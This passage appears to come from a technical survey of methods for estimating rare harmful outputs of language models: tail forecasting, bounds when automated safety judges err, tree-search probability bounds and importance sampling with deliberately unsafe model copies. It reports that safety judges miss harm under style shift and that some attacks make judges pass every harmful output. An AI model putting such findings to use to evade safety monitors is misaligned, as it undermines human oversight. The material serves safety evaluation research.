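For severe harms, evaluators may care more about the most dangerous query the model will receive than about the average one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that query's risk from a much smaller test. It defines $Q(n)$ as the query risk that only 1 in $n$ queries reaches or exceeds, and uses it to forecast the highest risk among $n$ queries.

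A test of 1,000 queries can't show $Q(100{,}000)$ directly, so they extrapolate. They first convert each query risk $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect that among the highest scores the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially. If $S(\psi)$ is that share, then

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

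They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ then gives the forecast score, $-(\ln n+b)/a$, which converts back into a probability.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by a constant. Suppose the test puts $Q(100)$ at 1 in 10,000 and $Q(1{,}000)$ at 1 in 1,000. The value of $-\ln p$ has then fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor repeatedly gives:

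| Number of queries | Forecast risk of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

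These results mostly concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful response. They reworded 309 original requests into 7,725 and, using 30% of these, predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well. But they split the requests at random, so most of the untested ones closely resembled tested ones, which made prediction much easier than it would be for requests from strangers.

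The extrapolation depends on the tests coming from the same distribution as real use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and they did not study changes in that distribution or attackers who adapt to the model. Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody could check such a forecast before release, which is a reason for caution about the last row of the table.

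*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines two further conditions. The high scores must follow a straight line, and the test must be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where they do. When both hold, a line through the ten highest scores tends to overestimate the worst risk, which is safer than underestimating it. But suppose that 1 in 10,000 queries is of a rare, high-risk kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing them, while a deployment of 90,000 will almost certainly include some. If the test misses them, the line describes only the milder queries, and the forecast can be far too low with no sign of trouble in the data.

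Real conversations give little reason to trust the straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several scores on WildChat, including toxicity and the probability of a harmful first word, and found that the shape of the extremes differed greatly between scores and between sample sizes. They suggest training models so that their failures are easier to forecast, which reduced forecast errors in two small experiments. The simplest form of this training often made failures easier to forecast by making the models riskier, so Schwarzer and Niekum blocked any adjustment that would have raised the risk on a task.

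## What if the harm labels may be wrong?

The estimates and limits so far mostly assume that the judge's labels are correct. Real judges vary too much to justify that assumption, since the four in the earlier comparison caught between 6% and 97% of the harmful responses. How much an evaluator can learn about the harm rate from the labels depends on what they know about the judge's mistakes.

### Labels from a judge of unknown accuracy

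Write $\theta$ for the harm rate, $w$ for the share of outputs that the judge flags, $s$ for its sensitivity and $t$ for its specificity. The judge flags a share $s$ of the harmful outputs and a share $1-t$ of the harmless ones, so

$$w=\theta\,s+(1-\theta)(1-t)$$

Suppose the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often. Then $s$ and $1-t$ both equal $w$, and the equation becomes $\theta w+(1-\theta)w=w$, which is true for every $\theta$ from 0 to 1. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, the economists Xiaohong Chen, Ashesh Rambachan and Elie Tamer use this case to prove that labels alone, however many there are, cannot rule out any harm rate. For example, a judge that flags 3% of outputs at random would produce the same labels whether none or all of the outputs were harmful.

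The proof still holds with more judges if $w$ is replaced with the probability of any pattern of verdicts, such as "the first two judges flag the output and the third does not". If every pattern is as likely for harmful outputs as for harmless ones, every harm rate is again consistent with the verdicts. Three judges that agree on 99% of outputs might all be reacting to swear words. Assuming that harmful outputs receive at least as many flags as harmless ones is not enough either, because they could still receive equally many.

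Agreement among judges is informative if their errors are independent given the truth, because independent judges would rarely make the same mistake on the same output. Statisticians have used this assumption since at least 1979 to estimate raters' accuracy without any true labels. The assumption fits language models poorly because they share training data and methods. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On 400 general pairs, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. By the design-effect formula, that correlation makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

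Even without true labels, contradictions can sometimes expose errors, because a model that affirms both a statement and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an error that models share and apply consistently produces no contradiction.

### Bounds from a floor on accuracy

Now suppose the evaluator can justify assuming that the judge's sensitivity is at least $a$ and its specificity is at least $b$. The judge then flags at least a share $a$ of the harmful outputs. These flagged harmful outputs make up at least $a\theta$ of all outputs and can't exceed the share the judge flagged, $w$, so $a\theta\le w$.

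For the other direction, count the most that the judge could have flagged. It could have flagged every harmful output, which contributes $\theta$, and at most a share $1-b$ of the harmless ones. So $w\le\theta+(1-b)(1-\theta)$. Rearranging both inequalities gives

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{w+b-1}{b}\right)\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;\min\left(1,\ \frac{w}{a}\right)$$

Every rate in this interval is possible, so narrowing it requires more information. The interval comes from solving a de Finetti-style linear program whose constraints are the share flagged and the two floors.

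With several judges, the harm rate must lie in all of their intervals, but sometimes no rate does. If one judge flags 2% of outputs with a specificity of at least 99.5%, the harm rate is at least 1.5%. If another flags 0.5% of the same outputs with a sensitivity of at least 80%, the rate is at most 0.625%. These bounds conflict, so the evaluator can tell without any true labels that at least one of the two assumed minimums, for specificity or sensitivity, is wrong.

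An evaluator could instead bound how often the judge's "harmless" verdicts are wrong, as in the earlier example where at most 0.2% of unflagged outputs were harmful. Unless reviewers measured that figure on the outputs in question, using it is risky because it restricts the harm rate before the evaluator has any data. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) makes this objection to an early COVID-19 analysis by Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, who assumed that 60% to 90% of negative test results were correct. That assumption implies that at least 10% of the people tested were infected, even if every test was negative. Stoye instead assumed a sensitivity of 70% to 95%, which is plausible whether the infection is rare or common.

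### Three judges of toxic text

The three economists tested their bounds on 1,000 responses that experts had already labelled, 65% of them as toxic. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. These models are now old, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

| Judge | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
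| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

All three judges flagged too few responses, but all three intervals contain the true rate, 65%. GPT-4's interval lies inside the other two, so combining the judges gives a range of 49.7% to 70.7%. A linear program that uses all eight patterns of verdicts gives the same range, so the two weaker judges did not narrow the range here.

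These bounds treat the measured sensitivities and specificities as exact. To allow for calibration error, the economists replaced them with Clopper-Pearson lower limits, chosen so that all six hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. GPT-4's lower limits were 75.5% and 82.3%, and the bounds widened to 46.8% and 74.4%. This interval still doesn't account for sampling error in the share flagged.

Discarding the judges' names widens the bounds more than calibration error does. An evaluator who records only how many judges flagged each response gets bounds of 34.8% and 73.1%, or 30.8% and 78.8% after allowing for calibration error. From the vote counts, the evaluator can recover only the average share flagged, 43.9%, and has to compare it with the judges' average accuracy, which Claude-2 lowers. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only vote counts were available, and *Partial Identification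 from LLM Prompts* reports bounds of 55.4% and 100%.

The study treated the experts' labels as correct. If those labels are unreliable too, the evaluator knows only ranges for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the tightest bounds for that case. The possible values of sensitivity and specificity are linked, so treating them as two separate ranges makes the final interval wider than necessary.

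### When harm is rare

Harmful output is much rarer from most chatbots than toxic text is in most toxic-text datasets. Suppose a judge flags 0.5% of a chatbot's outputs, with a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 99%. The upper bound on the harm rate is $0.005/0.8$, or 0.625%. The formula for the lower bound gives a negative number, so the lower bound is 0. The judge may wrongly flag up to 1% of harmless outputs, so every flag could be a false positive.

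The upper bound depends only on the sensitivity floor, and the lower bound only on the specificity floor. With 0.5% of outputs flagged, they are:

| Specificity at least | Lower bound | Sensitivity at least | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 50% | 1% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80% | 0.625% |
| 99.9% | 0.40% | 90% | 0.556% |
| 99.99% | 0.49% | 95% | 0.526% |

Even a mediocre floor on the judge's sensitivity gives a useful upper bound on the harm rate. A useful lower bound requires very high specificity, because the judge's false-alarm rate must be lower than the rate at which it flags outputs. But reviewers can get a lower bound without high specificity by reading the flagged outputs. If the judge flags 500 of 100,000 outputs and reviewers find that 200 of those are harmful, the lower bound is 0.2%.

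No such shortcut exists for the upper bound, which depends on harmful outputs that the judge passed. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 80%, an evaluator needs 14 harmful outputs if the judge catches them all, and 22 if it misses one. At a harm rate of 0.5%, people would have to review about 2,800 random outputs to find 14 harmful ones. That review also measures the harm rate directly, with an exact 95% interval of 0.27% to 0.84%, so the evaluator hardly needs the judge. Calibrating the judge is worthwhile when the evaluator can use the same sensitivity floor many times, or can establish it on harmful outputs from a source that takes less human review, such as red-teaming. In both cases, the floor has to hold for outputs other than the ones used to measure it.

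*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an automated judge monitoring a company's transaction agents flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, $w/a$ is zero for any positive $a$, so every sensitivity floor would have given an upper bound of zero despite the 23 defects. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a judge that caught each defect independently with a probability of 20%, roughly the measured sensitivity, would have had only a 0.6% chance of missing all 23. The 20% figure was based on patterns of defects instead of individual conversation turns, which may be why it was a poor guide to single defects.

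### Corrections that give a single estimate

A floor allows for the possibility that the judge is better than the evaluator has shown. If the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the first equation has only one unknown:

$$\theta=\frac{w+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. For GPT-4 in the toxicity study, it gives 65.0%, the same as the experts' figure. The match is not evidence that the method works, because all the inputs came from the same 1,000 responses, so the correction had to reproduce the experts' figure.

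If the evaluator knows upper as well as lower limits on GPT-4's accuracy, so that its sensitivity is between 75.5% and 83% and its specificity between 82.3% and 91%, the toxic share must be between 59% and 71%. The lower limits alone give a range of 46.8% to 74.4%. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) take similar ranges from a small human-labelled sample, but then choose the single failure rate that best fits all the data. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, but it introduces some bias if a range misses the true value.

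*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' responses. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of responses, and its error rates were estimated from the users' choices in a random 10% of them. The correction removed most of the bias in the win rates of six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges compared was accurate enough on the Chatbot Arena data to beat a simple average of the same number of human labels.

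The formula is unreliable when harms are rare. With 0.5% of outputs flagged, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, it gives a harm rate of −0.63%. If the specificity is 99.8%, the estimate becomes 0.38%. But if an evaluator measured that specificity on 1,000 harmless outputs, the uncertainty in the specificity alone would give the estimated harm rate a margin of about ±0.35 points. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge with a specificity of 96.8% and therefore reports zero whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of cases. Zero is a sensible lower bound in such cases, but reporting it as the estimate hides how much harm could be present.

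Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People label a small random sample of the outputs, the judge labels everything, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error in the sample from its overall result:

$$\hat\theta=\hat w_{\text{all}}-(\hat w_{\text{sample}}-\hat h_{\text{sample}})$$

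Here $\hat w$ is the share that the judge flags and $\hat h$ is the share that people label harmful. For example, a judge might flag 3.0% of 100,000 outputs. In a sample of 2,000, it flags 3.2%, while people label 2.0% harmful. The judge overstates harm by 1.2 points in the sample, so the estimate is 3.0% minus 1.2 points, or 1.8%. PPI++, a refinement of this method, gives the judge less weight when its labels correlate poorly with the human labels. If the judge is useless, the estimate is the 2.0% from the human labels.

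The basic estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, provided the human-labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this estimate is also more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimate from the same data.

These corrections only modestly reduce the number of human labels needed, though. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce that number by more than half. They found even smaller reductions in practice. When harm is rare, this limit can apply even to a very accurate judge. If 99.9% of a model's outputs are harmless, it applies to any judge that mislabels at least one output in 1,000.

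The corrections can also support a pass-or-fail test. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs flagged, then lowers that limit to allow for calibration error. If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, a harm limit of 0.1% converts to a flag limit of 1.079%. A model that never causes harm would still have 1% of its outputs flagged, so an error of 0.08 percentage points in the specificity would be larger than the difference between the two. In the paper's simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, every practical method did much worse than a test given the judge's exact error rates.

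### When the calibration data come from elsewhere

Evaluators often calibrate a judge on a set with many harmful outputs, because ordinary traffic contains so few. Suppose a judge has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity on both the calibration set and ordinary traffic, and half of the calibration set is harmful. The judge flags 40.5% of that set, which is 9.5 percentage points below the true rate. In ordinary traffic, where 0.5% of outputs are harmful, it flags 1.4%. Prediction-powered inference adds the 9.5 points and reports 10.9%, more than 20 times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 0.5%.

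Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the calibration set had a different share of correct answers from the test set. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the prediction-powered estimate did not. This advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) explains that this assumption is reasonable if only the proportion of harmful outputs changes. If the kinds of content also change, the judge's sensitivity and specificity may change too.

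*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can reverse a comparison when the error rates differ between models. The study used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions and applied one set of error rates to both. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the Rogan-Gladen comparison put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the formula magnifies such a mismatch by dividing by $s+t-1$, which was only 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++, calibrated separately on each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that also excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring $s+t-1$ separately for each model before trusting any correction.

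Safety judges have the same weakness. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of a dataset's outputs raised the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges that had done well in validation performed close to chance on outputs from new attacks and other models. A new definition of harm also requires fresh calibration, even if the prompt explains the definition. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when a definition conflicted with their built-in notion of safety.

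An evaluator can allow for some of this by lowering the floors on sensitivity and specificity. If a sensitivity of 80% might fall by 24 points in real use, the floor becomes 56%, and the upper bound in the rare-harm example rises from 0.625% to 0.89%, which is still useful. The lower bound is affected more by small changes. Lowering the specificity floor by only 0.3 points, from 99.9% to 99.6%, reduces the lower bound from 0.40% to 0.10%.

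When people try to fool the judge, the only defensible sensitivity floor is zero. Eiras and colleagues found attacks that made some judges pass every harmful output as safe. With a floor of zero, the upper bound on the harm rate for this traffic returns to 1 until people read a random sample of the outputs.

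## What can be proved from the model's own output probabilities?

An evaluator who samples responses learns only about the ones that happen to come up. Anyone with access to a model's weights can go further, because the model assigns a probability to every possible response, and software can calculate it whether or not the model has ever given that response. For a response $y$ made of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, the probability is

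$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000.

Each harmful response that the evaluator finds adds its probability to a lower bound on the query risk $r(x)$, and each harmless one subtracts its probability from the upper bound. If $Y_1$ contains the distinct responses that the judge has labelled harmful and $Y_0$ those it has labelled harmless, then

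$$\sum_{y\in Y_1}p(y\mid x)\;\le\;r(x)\;\le\;1-\sum_{y\in Y_0}p(y\mid x)$$

These bounds need no confidence level, because the evaluator calculates the probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample, but they assume the labels are correct.

### A partly explored tree

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree that splits at every token. The probability of reaching a branch equals the total probability of all responses that begin with the tokens leading to it. An unexplored branch therefore has a known total probability, but nobody knows how much of that probability belongs to harmful responses.

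Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, work through an invented example in which a model answers a request to list some files by writing a computer command. A response is harmful if it contains certain dangerous text, such as the delete command `rm`. Their algorithm always explores the most probable open branch next. The table restates their bounds in terms of harm:

| Latest response labelled | Known harmless | Known harmful | Undecided | Bounds on the query risk |
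|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 to 0.70 |
| `ls` | 0.48 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 to 0.52 |
| `echo ~` | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 to 0.42 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.42 |

This is de Finetti's linear program again. The unknowns are how much of each open branch's probability belongs to harmful outputs, which can be anywhere from none to all of it. The interval's width is the total probability of the open branches. This corresponds to the share of missing verdicts in the earlier example, but here the share is exact.

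*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* assumes that once the beginning of a response is harmful, every continuation is harmful too. Under this rule, every response in the file-listing example that begins with `rm` or with `chmod`, another forbidden command, could be counted as harmful as soon as that word appeared. The lower bound would rise from 0.09 to 0.17.

The rule always holds for a judge that looks for forbidden words, because later words can't remove earlier ones. It can fail for a judge that considers the whole response, because the response might quote a racist claim to refute it.

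No similar rule exists for harmless beginnings. Several of the harmful responses in the paper's experiments open with a warning that the activity is illegal and then give the information anyway. A response that begins harmlessly therefore can't be counted as harmless until it ends, so lowering the upper bound is much harder than raising the lower bound.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* applies the tree to four models that all refused 100 harmful requests when they picked the most probable token at each step. The analysis kept at most the two most likely tokens at each step, for eight tokens, and treated the discarded probability as unknown. The probability of harm within the tree was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The judge saw only eight tokens, so it was partly predicting how each response would continue. These figures are lower bounds on the probability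 of harm in complete responses only if its predictions are right.

### Searching for the harmful branches

A search that starts with the most probable responses of a well-trained model will mostly find refusals. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* therefore directs the search towards harmful responses. It takes 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from a model without safety restrictions, and records the internal activations they produce in the model under test. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gives a direction associated with harmful text.

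The algorithm scores each open branch by multiplying the branch's probability by how closely its activations match this direction. It expands the branch with the highest score and has the judge check each new continuation. If a continuation is harmful, the algorithm adds its probability to the lower bound and closes that branch. The algorithm uses half of its computing budget for this search and the other half to extend promising branches with their most probable next tokens until they become harmful or reach the length limit.

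The direction may be a poor guide to harm, especially in larger models. The search will then find fewer harmful responses and the lower bound will be smaller, but it will still be true because the sum includes only the probabilities of outputs that are actually harmful.

In two of the paper's experiments, ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harm at all:

| Model | Lower bound from the tree | 95% upper limit from sampling |
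|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | $4.25\times10^{-7}$ | 5.2% |
| Phi-4 | $2.27\times10^{-14}$ | 26.4% |

The upper limits are exact Clopper-Pearson limits. They are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 69 complete responses from Llama and 12 from Phi-4. For Llama, the two results give a range whose upper end is about 120,000 times its lower end.

Each experiment used a single prompt that asked about a dangerous substance, and the judge flagged any response containing one of three chemical names. It would therefore flag a warning that mentioned one of the names and miss dangerous advice that didn't. A bound for one prompt also adds little to a bound on the overall harm rate. If the Llama prompt made up one in a million requests, its bound would raise the lower bound on the overall rate by only about $4\times10^{-13}$.

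Ordinary sampling gives much better lower limits than the tree search when harm is common. For another prompt, 10% of the responses sampled from Llama 3.1 8B were harmful, which gives a 95% lower limit of 2.7%. The tree search proved a lower limit of only $6\times10^{-16}$, because the harm was spread over a huge number of different responses and the search could count only those it had found.

The bounds also depend on how the model chooses its tokens. The algorithm uses the probabilities after applying the temperature setting and restricting each choice to the $K$ most likely tokens. In one experiment, raising $K$ from 10 to 20 increased the lower bound from about $10^{-17}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$. The true risk may have changed far less, since the search may have worked better the second time. But a bound calculated for one setting isn't valid for a product that uses another, because removing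 unlikely tokens makes the remaining ones more probable.

### Why the upper bound stays high

Wadhwa and colleagues calculated both bounds for five models on 300 prompts that pressed them to write toxic text. They capped responses at 32 tokens and used an automated toxicity classifier as the judge. For each prompt, the search continued until no open branch had a probability above 0.1%, or until it had run the model 2,500 times. They also checked whether the bounds proved that the toxic probability was above or below 10%:

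| Model | Average bounds on toxic probability | Prompts proved above 10% | Prompts proved at or below 10% | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2% to 31.6% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.4% to 43.4% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.6% to 99.6% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.3% to 96.9% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.3% to 97.8% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Taking the most probable branches first made a large difference. For Gemma, drawing responses at random and adding up the probabilities of the distinct ones proved only 52 prompts to be above 10%, even though it ran the model more than three times as often. The same team proved that no search can resolve everything above a given probability with fewer runs than theirs. Their own version of the harm-directed search proved fewer prompts risky with the same budget. It could prove none safe, because it calculates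 only a lower bound on harm.

The upper bounds show that 142 of the prompts meet a 10% standard for Qwen3-4B. But the average gap between the bounds is 21 to 39 percentage points, far too wide to verify a standard such as one in 1,000. Each open branch is improbable, but there are so many that their total probability remains large.

The number of responses an evaluator must check grows quickly with response length. To bring the upper bound on the harmful rate down to 1%, the evaluator must show that responses making up 99% of the total probability are harmless. If no token ever has a probability above 90%, no 100-token response can be more likely than about 1 in 38,000, so the evaluator would need to check at least 37,000 of them. For 300-token responses, the minimum is over 50 trillion.

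Even a model that almost always refuses is hard to prove safe, because it can phrase a refusal in many ways. In a test of a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues found 301 cases in which the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse. They could prove the answer safe in only one of these cases, and most of the others stayed undecided.

### Importance sampling gives estimates without the guarantee

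An evaluator who can't explore enough of the tree can estimate the missing part instead. Importance sampling draws responses from a second model $q$, which produces harmful output more often, and then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues use the estimator

$$\hat r(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(x,y_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of responses drawn from $q$. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the second model does so once in 10. Each harmful response then has a weight of about 0.001. In 500 draws the evaluator would see about 50 of them, and the estimate would be $50\times0.001/500$, or one in 10,000. With 500 draws from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harm.

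The researchers make the second, unsafe model by weakening the internal direction that leads the original model to refuse. They can also blend the two models' token probabilities, or let the unsafe model write only the opening of a response and the original write the rest. Both techniques keep the weights more even. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates.

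The estimator is right on average if the second model can produce every harmful response that the original can, but a single estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose the original model gives openly harmful answers once in 100,000 times and hides the same information in a story once in 1,000. The second model gives open answers 10% of the time, but writes the story only once in 100,000 times. With 500 draws, there is a 99.5% chance that no story appears. The estimate will then be about one in 100,000, roughly 100 times too low, and the draws will vary so little that the estimate looks precise. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, a story will appear with a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to about 20%.

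Large overestimates must be rare, however. The estimate is never negative and its average is no higher than the true risk, so it is at least 20 times the true risk in at most 5% of runs. An evaluator who fixes the second model before drawing the responses can therefore divide the estimate by 20 and report the result as a 95% lower limit on the risk. No similar guarantee covers underestimates, which are the more dangerous error in a safety test.

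Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per request. That is too few to check a risk far below one in 10,000, so their smallest estimates remain unconfirmed. The responses do prove that the query risk is above zero for many requests. As with the Llama and Qwen models described earlier, far more requests drew at least one harmful response when 10,000 were sampled than when the model always picked its most likely token. The share of requests rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

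A bound for one prompt may not hold for a paraphrase, because rewording can change the risk by several orders of magnitude. Ordinary sampling confirmed the effect in a test of 100 requests with 100 responses each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11 of the requests in their original wording and to 61 in the rewording with the highest estimated risk.

### Training a model to fail more often

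Steering a model towards harm requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which may be hard to get if the behaviour is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead adjust a copy of the model's weights until the event becomes common. Their training objective rewards a signal that rises as the event becomes more likely, and penalises the copy for moving too far from the original. The penalty's strength changes during training, depending on how uneven the importance weights are.

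An ideal copy would multiply the probability of every harmful response by the same factor, $1/r(x)$. Every draw would then be harmful and have a weight of exactly $r(x)$, so one draw would be enough to find the risk. Nobody can build this copy directly without already knowing the risk, but it shows that a copy must preserve the relative frequencies of the different kinds of harm as well as produce harm more often.

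For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 draws to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. The method was still about 950 times as efficient as ordinary sampling when the computation used for training was included. But for an event with a probability of 0.66%, training made the method use more than 140 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

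Yang and colleagues tested small models and simple events, mostly the appearance of a particular word, because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. For real harms, the training signal would have to cover every important way of causing them. If the signal misses one, training may make harm caused that way even harder to sample while the observed weights look steady. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

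### Which safety claims the bounds can settle

A lower bound from the tree can disprove a claim that a risk is extremely small. If a developer claimed that the Llama prompt above had less than a one in 10 million chance of drawing a flagged response, the bound of $4.25\times10^{-7}$ would refute it. If the true rate equaled that bound, an evaluator using ordinary sampling would need about 7 million responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flagged response. A tiny lower bound is not evidence of safety, because the search may have missed flagged responses.

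When prompts are sampled at random, results for single prompts can be used to bound the average harm rate across the collection they came from. Gemma's 281 toxic cases came from a random sample of 300 combinations of requests and adversarial instructions. The exact 95% interval for the share of combinations whose toxic probability can be proved to exceed 10% is 90.3% to 96.1%. The average toxic rate across all combinations is therefore at least 9%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to that collection of attacks, and extending it to real use requires the kind of link between test and deployment discussed earlier.

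Upper bounds are most useful when responses are very short. If a model must approve or reject a payment with a single token, one run gives the exact probability of each answer for that prompt. But if the model reasons first, the answer's probability depends on the reasoning, and there are too many possible chains of reasoning to check them all. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled 50 chains for each prompt and calculated bounds on the answer that followed. For one model, the answer to 7 of 10 toxicity prompts was provably risky after some chains and provably safe after others. The bounds are certain for each sampled chain, but any conclusion about the whole prompt is still a statistical estimate.

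## What does a clean run show without a full prior?

An evaluator who can't compute a model's output probabilities has only test results to go on. After 520 clean tests, three different priors gave 95% upper limits on the harm rate between 0.20% and 0.57%, and the tests could not show which prior was right. An evaluator who can't defend any single prior can instead state a few weaker judgments and work out what every prior consistent with them implies.

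### Exchangeable trials

A person treats trials as exchangeable if they give the same probability to any two series of results that differ only in order. With three tests, they must give "harmful, clean, clean" the same probability as "clean, clean, harmful". De Finetti set out the idea in a 1937 paper that Vicig and Seidenfeld count among the foundations of later work on imprecise probabilities.

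Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If the trials were independent with a known chance of harm, 520 clean results would not change anyone's expectation for the next trial. Exchangeable results can be informative because they share a rate that the person doesn't know.

Fortini and Petrone (2024) stress in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that exchangeability describes a person's information, not a physical mechanism. In their example, an urn contains an unknown mix of two colours, and the mix is fixed rather than picked at random. A person who thinks the order of the draws is uninformative will still assign the same probabilities as if someone had picked the mix from a prior and then drawn balls with replacement. Similarly, a given chatbot in a given deployment has one harm rate, which the evaluator doesn't know.

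De Finetti's representation theorem makes this precise. If the series is exchangeable and could continue indefinitely, the probability of any particular series of $n$ results with $k$ harmful ones is

$$\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dF(p)$$

for exactly one distribution $F$ over rates $p$. This $F$ is the prior, and it is also the person's distribution for the long-run share of harmful results. The judgment that order doesn't matter therefore leads to the binomial model with an unknown rate, but it leaves $F$ completely open. De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2008), in *Exchangeable lower previsions*, extend the theorem to people who state only lower and upper previsions.

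### What order alone can bound

After $n$ clean trials, the chance that the next one is harmful is

$$P(\text{harm next}\mid n\text{ clean})=\frac{E[\,p\,(1-p)^n\,]}{E[\,(1-p)^n\,]}$$

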